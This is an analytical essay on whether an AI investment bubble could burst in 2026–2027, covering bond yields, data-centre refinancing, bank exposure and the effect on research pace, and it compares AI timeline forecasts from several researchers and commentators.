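Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of the investment firm Rockefeller International, expects the bond market to end the boom. In *Why America's debt binge is starting to matter*, Sharma (2026) warned in September that the boom could fail if the yield on ten-year American government bonds rose decisively above 5%. The yield was then about 4.8%, according to Zhang Yaqi's account of the column in Wallstreetcn. The government was running deficits of about 6% of GDP and had more than $40 trillion of debt, so it was competing with AI companies for the same lenders. Sharma put annual revenue from AI applications at about $200 billion and spending on infrastructure at more than $1 trillion, which leaves a large gap for investors to fill.

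Higher bond yields also make shares less attractive. A share that costs 30 times its annual earnings earns 3.3% a year on its price, so investors will choose it over a government bond paying 5% only if they expect those earnings to grow. According to Sharma, every major bubble of the past 300 years ended after borrowing costs rose markedly for the companies at its centre. Both booms described above fit this pattern, but interest rates have also risen many times without causing a crash.

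Some analysts reply that ten-year yields were above 5% for most of the 1990s, when shares did very well. Sharma answers that the government ended that decade with a surplus, whereas its debt to the public is now close to 100% of GDP. In an October essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he again named rising long-term rates as the likely trigger. The yield was near 5% by late that month, according to *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion as Investors Doubt Its AI* (2026), so his threshold may soon be tested. However, 5% itself is not special, and the effect of higher rates would probably build gradually.

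Higher interest rates would hurt the weakest borrowers first. *Ruchir Sharma vede o bulă avansată pe piața AI* (Preda, 2026) puts the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out chips, at about $50 billion. If CoreWeave had to refinance all of it at a rate one percentage point higher, it would pay another $500 million a year in interest, an increase of about a fifth over its recent bill. Alphabet or Microsoft could cover that amount with a few days' profit.

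Refinancing can also cause trouble even when a borrower has never missed a payment. Developers often build data centres with loans of three to five years, so many loans from 2024 and 2025 fall due in 2027 and 2028. Suppose a campus earns $800 million a year after running costs. Investors who want an 8% return would value it at $10 billion, and a bank might lend 90% of that value, $9 billion. If investors later want 10%, the campus is worth $8 billion and the bank will lend only $7.2 billion. The owner must find $1.8 billion or sell, even though the tenant has paid all its rent. In its spring assessment, the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* warned of this combination of high debt, higher rates and upcoming refinancing.

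A large company could also set off a crash by cutting its spending. If the four biggest spenders cut their planned $740 billion by a fifth, suppliers would lose about $148 billion of orders a year. The first company to cut might see its own shares rise. A 20% cut would have raised Alphabet's third-quarter free cash flow from minus $9.1 billion to about $1.2 billion. Each company is discouraged from cutting first by the fear of losing customers to the others, but once one did, the rest would have less reason to keep building.

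Missed revenue targets would probably cause both problems, since lenders and cloud companies are relying on the laboratories' growth. Anthropic's signed commitments average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, about two thirds more than its current annual revenue. If its sales stopped growing, it would have to raise more money, renegotiate or default, and the lenders financing its landlords would have to reconsider every similar contract.

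### Who would lose money

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in financing AI computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). This total covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, private lenders and electricity companies, so it includes some very safe borrowers. A 5% loss would be about $50 billion, less than JPMorgan Chase alone earned in 2024. That would hurt the banks but probably wouldn't cause a banking crisis unless they had other losses at the same time.

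Losses elsewhere are harder to trace. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the leases, contracts and guarantees of seven technology companies have grown faster than their debt. Chip designers often guarantee part of the future value of the chips that smaller companies use as security for loans. If the price of used chips fell, the designers would have to pay on these guarantees just as they were selling fewer new chips.

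The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) suggests that euro-area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets but could suffer through their links with investment funds, insurers and other non-banks. It also warns that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to gauge. Lenders may therefore struggle to tell sound borrowers from weak ones during a crash, and may refuse to lend to either.

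A crash would probably hurt the wider economy most through falling share prices. The ten biggest companies in the S&P 500, all heavily involved in AI, make up almost 40% of its value. In October 2025 the economist Gita Gopinath estimated that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and cut GDP growth by about two percentage points. South Korea may be even more vulnerable. By Sharma's figures, its stock market's value rose from $1.5 trillion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 trillion in the summer of 2026, largely because of two memory-chip makers. He expects a crash to spread from the United States to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

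Some technology companies' profits also depend on the boom in share prices. Alphabet gained $99 billion in the second quarter on its stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic, then lost $8.7 billion on them in the third, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). A crash would turn more of these gains into losses. Those losses wouldn't reduce the cash Alphabet has to spend, but they would make its results look worse when investors were already nervous.

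### Two market falls in 2026

China's STAR 50 index, which consists largely of AI and chip companies, fell 40% within four months of its peak on 30 June. The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) puts the loss at about $480 billion. Two chipmakers, MetaX and Moore Threads, lost half their value. Sterling reports that the CSI 300, a broader index of large Chinese companies, lost 8.5% in October, its worst month in more than a decade.

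*China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026) reports that the STAR 50 gained about 75% between April and June, before the fall. A 40% loss after a 75% gain leaves an index 5% above where it started, so the crash mostly erased one spring's gains. At their peak, shares in the index cost nearly 250 times the previous year's earnings and more than 80 times the next year's forecast earnings, which means investors expected profits to roughly triple. In late October they still cost about 100 times past earnings, compared with 30 times for the Nasdaq 100.

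The Straits Times article found no obvious trigger for the selling. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat of American bans on Chinese equipment in data centres, and investors also worried about demand for AI. The possible bans explain part of the fall, because shares in two makers of optical parts that sell to American data centres dropped by about 60%. Nobody in the article blamed a failure of the models. Sharma said Chinese models were close to the best American ones, cost less and were gaining users abroad.

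Alphabet announced its third-quarter results on 28 October. Its shares fell by more than 10% that evening and by nearly 13% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout amid AI spending* (Miller, 2026) calls the drop one of the largest losses of market value in history. Revenue was 0.3% below analysts' forecasts. Earnings were $2.12 a share against a forecast of about $3.01, though 55 cents of the gap came from the loss on Alphabet's investments in other companies.

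Alphabet's AI business had done well that quarter, with cloud revenue doubling and the Gemini app reaching a billion users. But advertising growth disappointed investors, and the plan to spend significantly more in 2027 worried them. The fund manager David Wagner said the market was worried about AI taking business from Google's search engine (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). That fear grows as AI improves, because better chatbots give people less reason to use a search engine.

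Capability had not dropped or stalled before either fall. The longest time horizon that METR measured rose from 12 hours in March to 27 hours in November, and AI solved its first Millennium problem in September, while the Chinese index was falling. Investors may have been worrying about progress in later years, but the reported reasons are about prices, politics, advertising and cost.

Valuations can also come down without a crash. In March, John Higgins of the research firm Capital Economics told Fortune (2026) that the AI bubble had arguably already burst, because big technology companies' shares had become cheaper relative to earnings since about October 2025. The Federal Reserve also found that the ratio of share prices to expected earnings had fallen over the past year because expected earnings had risen, although the ratio was still high by historical standards.

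### How a crash would slow research

A crash would take time to affect research, because companies would finish many of the data centres already under construction. After that, AI developers would buy fewer new chips. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the effect. If *T* is the current doubling time of the time horizon, *s* is the share of progress that comes from growing compute, and the growth rate of compute falls to a fraction *f* of its present level, the new doubling time is

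*T* / (1 − *s*(1 − *f*))

With *T* at 3.6 months and both *s* and *f* at one half, the doubling time is 3.6/0.75, or 4.8 months. If all the progress comes from compute, it rises to 7.2 months. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year, and halving that exponential rate would still leave it growing 2.2-fold a year. The table includes a harsher case in which budgets stop growing and compute increases only because chips get cheaper.

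| Growth in compute | Doubling time if compute supplies half of progress | Doubling time if it supplies all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year (present trend) | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.2× a year (growth rate halved) | 4.8 months | 7.2 months |
| 1.5× a year (budgets frozen) | 5.8 months | 14.5 months |
| None | 7.2 months | No further progress |

At the present pace, a 27-hour horizon would reach 270 hours after a year. It would reach about 150 hours if the doubling time were 4.8 months, and about 86 hours if it were 7.2 months. Even the 7.2-month doubling time is close to the pace METR measured between 2019 and early 2025, so it would not be a plateau.

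The 4.8-month figure is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate even with less compute for experiments. If compute grows 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, a laboratory would have about half the compute it had planned for after ten months, and a fifth after two years. In Greenblatt's formula, progress on algorithms depends on research compute to the power of 0.45, so half the planned compute would cut that progress to 73% of the expected rate, and a fifth would cut it to 48%. Including this effect raises the doubling time from 4.8 months to 5.8 after ten months and to 7.3 after two years. By then, the doubling time is about the same as if compute had supplied all the progress from the start.

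Slower progress would also leave researchers with weaker AI assistants than they would otherwise have, which would slow research further. Laboratories short of money might also take chips away from experiments to keep serving paying customers.

### Cheap chips and rich survivors

Surplus capacity would offset some of this. If a lab's budget fell by 40% but rental prices fell by half, it could rent 20% more computing power than before. Prices could fall far below the roughly $2.35 an hour that one-year H100 contracts cost in March. A chip that costs $3,000 a year to run and is rented out 80% of the time covers its running costs at about 43 cents an hour. Someone who bought it from a bankrupt owner for $5,000, with three years of use left, could earn a 10% return by charging about 70 cents an hour.

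Laboratories with long contracts would get little of this benefit, because they would still owe the old price. A competitor without such contracts could rent similar chips for much less than Anthropic pays, unless Anthropic renegotiated. The discount would also be temporary, because the chips would age and companies would order fewer replacements.

Companies with other sources of profit could continue their research through a crash. Alphabet earned $40.6 billion of operating profit in the third quarter, and it paid for Waymo throughout the self-driving slump, while Ford and GM gave up. The four largest spenders could cut their capital expenditure heavily and still exceed their combined 2023 total of $154 billion. OpenAI would be in more danger, because its plan needs several more years of outside money. Anthropic has $81.3 billion from its stock-market debut, but that would cover only about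 eight months of its commitments at their average level for late 2027 to 2030.

Sharma expects a shake-out among about 70,000 AI start-ups, with a few survivors continuing to develop the technology. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models, so their failure would reduce sales and experiments with customers more than research on the models. Researchers who lost their jobs could move to the survivors. But the field would lose some variety, which matters if the next advance comes from a small company with an unusual idea.

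A financial crash would therefore probably slow AI progress for a few years without stopping it. The damage would be worst if lenders stopped lending to the laboratories at the same time as the large technology companies reduced their own research.

### If capability stalls first

The crash could also happen if the best models stopped improving. Open-weight models would then catch up, and AI labs could no longer keep their prices high.

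Suppose a laboratory has revenue of $100 million and spends $40 million on serving customers and $30 million on training new models, leaving a profit of $30 million. If competition halves its prices and usage stays the same, revenue falls to $50 million and it loses $20 million. The laboratory could then stop training and earn a $10 million profit from its existing models. It would survive, but investors who had paid for rapid growth would lose most of their money.

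If AI progress stalled, cloud companies might still fill their data centres at lower rents, but they would have little reason to build new ones for larger training runs. With less compute, researchers would find it harder to restart progress, so a temporary stall could become a long one. Something similar happened to expert systems in the 1980s, when poor results drove away customers and then funding.

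The order of events would help distinguish a crash caused by stalled AI progress from a purely financial one. In a stall, new models would stop passing tasks that the old ones failed, and then prices and investment would fall. In a financial crash, lenders or shareholders would withdraw while models were still improving, and progress would slow later. Cheap chips would help much more after a financial crash, because more compute would still improve the models. After a stall, researchers would need new ideas first.

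## Forecasts of slowdown, plateau and compounding growth

Forecasts from 2026 put the arrival of AI that can do most intellectual work anywhere from 2027 to the 2050s. The earliest dates come mostly from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). At the end of the month he released *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update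 Their AI Timelines* (2026), whose panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

Two other forecasts are for 2027. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, who lost several bets on self-driving cars, gave a one-in-three chance of a very powerful AI within a year. Elon Musk made the boldest prediction in a post, which the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026).

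| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May | Experts on the panel | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Survey |
| April–May | Superforecasters on the panel | Same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 | Survey |
| 31 August | Musk | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | By the end of 2027 | None given |
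| 10 November | AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 | Trends and a model |
| 10 November | AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Trends and a model |
| 13 November | Patel | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 | Comparison with mathematics |
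| November | Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown | Scenario and judgment |
| 27 November | Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Judgment |
| 27 November | Erdil | Same as Kokotajlo | About 20% before 2029 | Judgment |
| 27 November | Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Judgment |

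Nobody in the table forecasts a plateau. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the same event, but most of the other forecasts are about different events. For example, AI could take over AI research and still be unable to do every office job.

Different wording can't explain the gap between Patel and the panel, though, because Patel expects a harder milestone, AI that matches the best expert in every field, about twenty years sooner. The panel did require that the AI cost no more than five times as much as human labour and that most panellists agree it has arrived. But timing probably matters more, since the panel answered before AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem and before METR studied Anthropic.

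The panel's forecast of 2050 also implies a lower chance by that year than it seems to, because it is conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. For a single forecaster with these numbers, the chance by 2050 would be 80% of 50%, or 40%, and it would not reach 50% until about 2057. The median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

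### Why some forecasters expect compounding in 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that occurs five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of this was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

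They then used several methods to estimate when AI could replace human AI researchers. Some use "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which research is worth doing.

| Method | AI can replace human researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
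| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

These results are less independent than they look, because several start from METR's estimate or from other data about Anthropic. The February date also relies on taking a rough estimate as fact. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance of being real should then raise that to only about 14%. The original 4% may have been far too low, and the group is trying to work out where its model went wrong, but the surprising result is also a reason to doubt METR's measurement.

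The forecast is even more sensitive to how fast the speed-up is growing. In one version of the model, AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts coding speed-ups by subtracting one from the speed-up, since a speed-up of one means AI adds nothing, and extending the growth of the remainder. If we do the same here, AI's contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months, and progress would be almost ten times as fast by November 2027. If the true figures were 1.3 and 1.5, the contribution would double only every eight months, and progress would be 2.4 times as fast by then. Both pairs of figures are compatible with METR's data.

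Patel relies more on what happened in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours. Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research, because companies care more about whether training methods work than about theory. He also thinks that patiently combining known ideas could produce many useful discoveries. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that they could have invented it two years earlier.

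The weak point in this argument is checking whether new ideas work. A computer can check a Lean proof without training anything, but testing a new training method requires an experiment, and researchers already seem to have more ideas than compute to test them. Patel also concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. His forecast, like Kokotajlo's, assumes that automated researchers will fix such weaknesses soon after taking over the work.

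### Why others expect slower growth

Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about a "software-only singularity". In it, the feedback loop in AI research continues on a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed real-world data for long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years because he considers the evidence for it too weak. If he is right, each large advance will still require more chips and data, so progress can't get far ahead of data centre construction.

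Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam (an online shop with a huge range of games) and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo agree that even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion is high enough for governments to need a plan.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly even if it becomes very capable. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades because companies had to reorganise their work around them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), written later to clear up misunderstandings of this view, they point out that a disappointing model doesn't prove it, nor does a good model refute it.

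Anthropic reported in September that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Patel cites this as evidence that compounding is close. Narayanan thinks it shows only that researchers are delegating more tasks, and that several steps remain between delegation and faster scientific progress. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but output has grown only moderately and the benefit to users remains unclear. He thinks AI can take over any task that someone can specify, and that people will do the unspecifiable work between those tasks.

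The argument depends on that remaining work staying important and slow. It doesn't rely on today's models having poor judgment, which Narayanan accepts may soon improve, and this makes his case stronger. But he makes a large exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he published in July, where he defends the view "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a sudden break (Narayanan, 2026). Kokotajlo and Patel predict such a break, and we can't use Narayanan's view to judge how likely it is.

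Marcus argues on financial grounds that AI companies use similar methods and data, so none can keep a lead for long, and competition drives down prices while training costs rise. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. He argues that if the companies can't make a profit, investors will eventually stop paying for their chips, causing a crash and then slower progress.

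His argument fits OpenAI better than Anthropic. OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, while Anthropic roughly broke even before its charges for employees' donations. Anthropic's prices have fallen too, but its existing customers' spending has risen about ninefold in a year. Marcus assumes that competition will remove the profit from that growth. This may well happen if open-weight models catch up, but they have not yet.

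### Which forecasters have been right

Most forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on tests since early 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts, including Todd's own, with results from the past 18 months. Todd writes about AI and belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In the table below, FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics questions, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

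| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annual revenue rate in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
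| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecast that the leading laboratories' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 now looks too high. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the last one by the end of 2027. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported a more optimistic expert forecast, a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. If the chance were the same in each of the fifteen years, it would be about 6% a year, so even these experts would have been surprised to see it happen so soon. Todd notes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, foresaw this kind of progress. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

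Another collection of forecasts makes AI look overhyped. By early September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a small sample, and the site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions. The two collections are compatible, because forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and coding and how quickly its revenue would grow, while some famous people have overestimated how quickly it would affect jobs. Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by now.

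Heads of AI companies tend to predict developments somewhat too early. Todd estimates that what they predict will happen in six months usually takes six to eighteen. Musk is an exception. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, and his new forecast for the end of 2027 is at least as ambitious. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on each forecast, but Musk did not reply.

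Forecasts of METR's time horizon have done better than forecasts of test scores, partly because the forecasters could extend a known trend. In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. Within two months, Cotra called that too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR's November figure is 27 hours, well inside the original range. The revised guess now looks much too high, but METR's new tasks are harder, so a model could still have a horizon of over 100 hours on the kind of task Cotra had in mind.

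Another forecast, from February, was that growth in the horizon would soon slow because reinforcement learning would become too expensive to keep expanding so quickly. The doubling time would return from about three and a half months to seven by late 2026 or 2027. In November METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months, so the slowdown has not started on schedule. Like Ord's argument about the cost of reinforcement learning, the forecast didn't allow for pretraining to improve again.

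Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged it unlikely that AI would complete one-month tasks with 80% success by the start of 2028, a cautious forecast that has held up so far. If the best model can now complete tasks of about 5.4 hours with 80% success, and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one working month around May 2028. A fairly small acceleration would move that date before the start of 2028 and prove the forecast wrong.

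### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described the full automation of coding in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as it described. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July.

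In the scenario, full coding automation arrives about 21 months after publication and superintelligence about 32 months after. At 65% of that pace, they would arrive in late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, around August 2027 and November 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned in February that training compute and research staff would grow more slowly later, which would delay both dates, while automated research would bring them forward.

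*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, but it has been closer than most forecasts. The group behind it did the grading, but Todd reaches a similar figure of 70% to 90%, citing the group's August update. Naam is much more critical because companies' own data show agents completing far shorter tasks than the scenario described. Both assessments could be right if AI does better on tests and revenue than on ordinary research work.

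The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved back and forth. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI could replace human researchers, a harder milestone, before 2029, and by November all the authors thought it likely in 2027. Dates that move by a year or more in a few months are a poor basis for a five-year investment, although it is reasonable to change a forecast in response to evidence.

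### Robotaxis and market crashes

Robotaxi forecasts for the rest of the decade are mostly about growth, since the basic service already works. In 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast about 35,000 robotaxis in American ride-hailing by 2030, with annual revenue of about $7 billion. Waymo had about 3,800 cars in September 2026, and its fleet would have to grow by almost 70% a year to supply all 35,000. Uber and Nvidia have a more ambitious target of 100,000 self-driving vehicles worldwide, and plan to start expanding towards it in 2027.

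When Waymo reaches its goal of a million rides a week depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Its national total rose from about 400,000 in February to perhaps 600,000 in September, a pace that would double it every year. At that pace it would reach a million in mid-2027, but at its recent California growth rate of 20% a year, it would take until mid-2029. New cities make the faster pace plausible, but the freeway ban makes it harder.

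Market crashes are harder to forecast because people disagree about what counts as one. On 16 November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man?* that the AI bubble seemed to have finally popped. He reported six-month share price falls of 29% for Nvidia, 35% for Oracle and 54% for CoreWeave. Greenwood and colleagues' study of past booms defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% across a whole industry. Of these three companies, only CoreWeave had fallen that much.

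The same problem affects prediction markets. If a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 when AI shares crash, traders are giving a crash, as the contract defines it, roughly a 20% chance. By Marcus's figures, a contract that paid out if Nvidia lost a quarter of its value in six months would have paid this autumn, while one that required a 40% loss would not. Prices from two markets are comparable only if their rules and deadlines match.

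Marcus wondered whether the falling market would affect Anthropic's stock-market debut, which took place three days later and raised a record sum. He had also expected Nvidia to finance fewer customers after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, but NPR reported that Huang returned on 23 November. Marcus has warned about the finances of generative AI since August 2023 and admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. He could still be right about the finances, but his forecasts have been of little use for deciding when to sell.

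### What to look for by the end of 2027

The AI Futures Project's main milestone, the full automation of AI research, is hard to observe because no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers as a test. Hiring is a good substitute. If Anthropic and OpenAI are still competing for human researchers at the end of 2027, their managers evidently don't think AI can replace those researchers. This would count only moderately against the project's forecast. Kokotajlo gives slightly better than even odds that full automation happens in 2027. Someone who gave it a 10% chance would think a year without it about twice as likely as he does, so such a year should double the odds in favour of the more cautious view.

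METR's time horizon probably can't settle by the end of 2027 whether progress is compounding. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to about 330 by then. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last, it will reach about 500, and METR's estimates may be too rough to distinguish the two. A return to seven-month doublings would be easier to see, because the horizon would reach only about 100 hours, and it would be strong evidence against compounding. A horizon still near 27 hours would suggest a plateau, which would surprise almost all of the forecasters.

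The survey panel's forecasts may get their first clear test within months. The median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. If AI can already complete 5.4-hour tasks at that success rate, it could reach eight hours early in 2027. That would be a reason to bring the panel's later dates forward too, although succeeding at software tasks is much easier than matching professionals in every office job.

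Erdil would be wrong about compounding if a laboratory's models improved several times faster without many more chips. If AI still can't beat every game on Steam or fold laundry at human speed, even his forecast will have been too optimistic. The strongest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be a company that handed whole research projects to AI, including the decisions between tasks, and then made discoveries much faster. If companies automate nearly every task and progress barely changes, Narayanan will have been right that the work between tasks limits progress.

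At the end of 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage discussed ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027. Ordinary people could meet some of them, but only exceptional people could meet the others, so AI meeting most of them would be strong evidence against Marcus's view of the technology. Several quarters of operating profit at both OpenAI and Anthropic while prices keep falling would be evidence against his view of the business.
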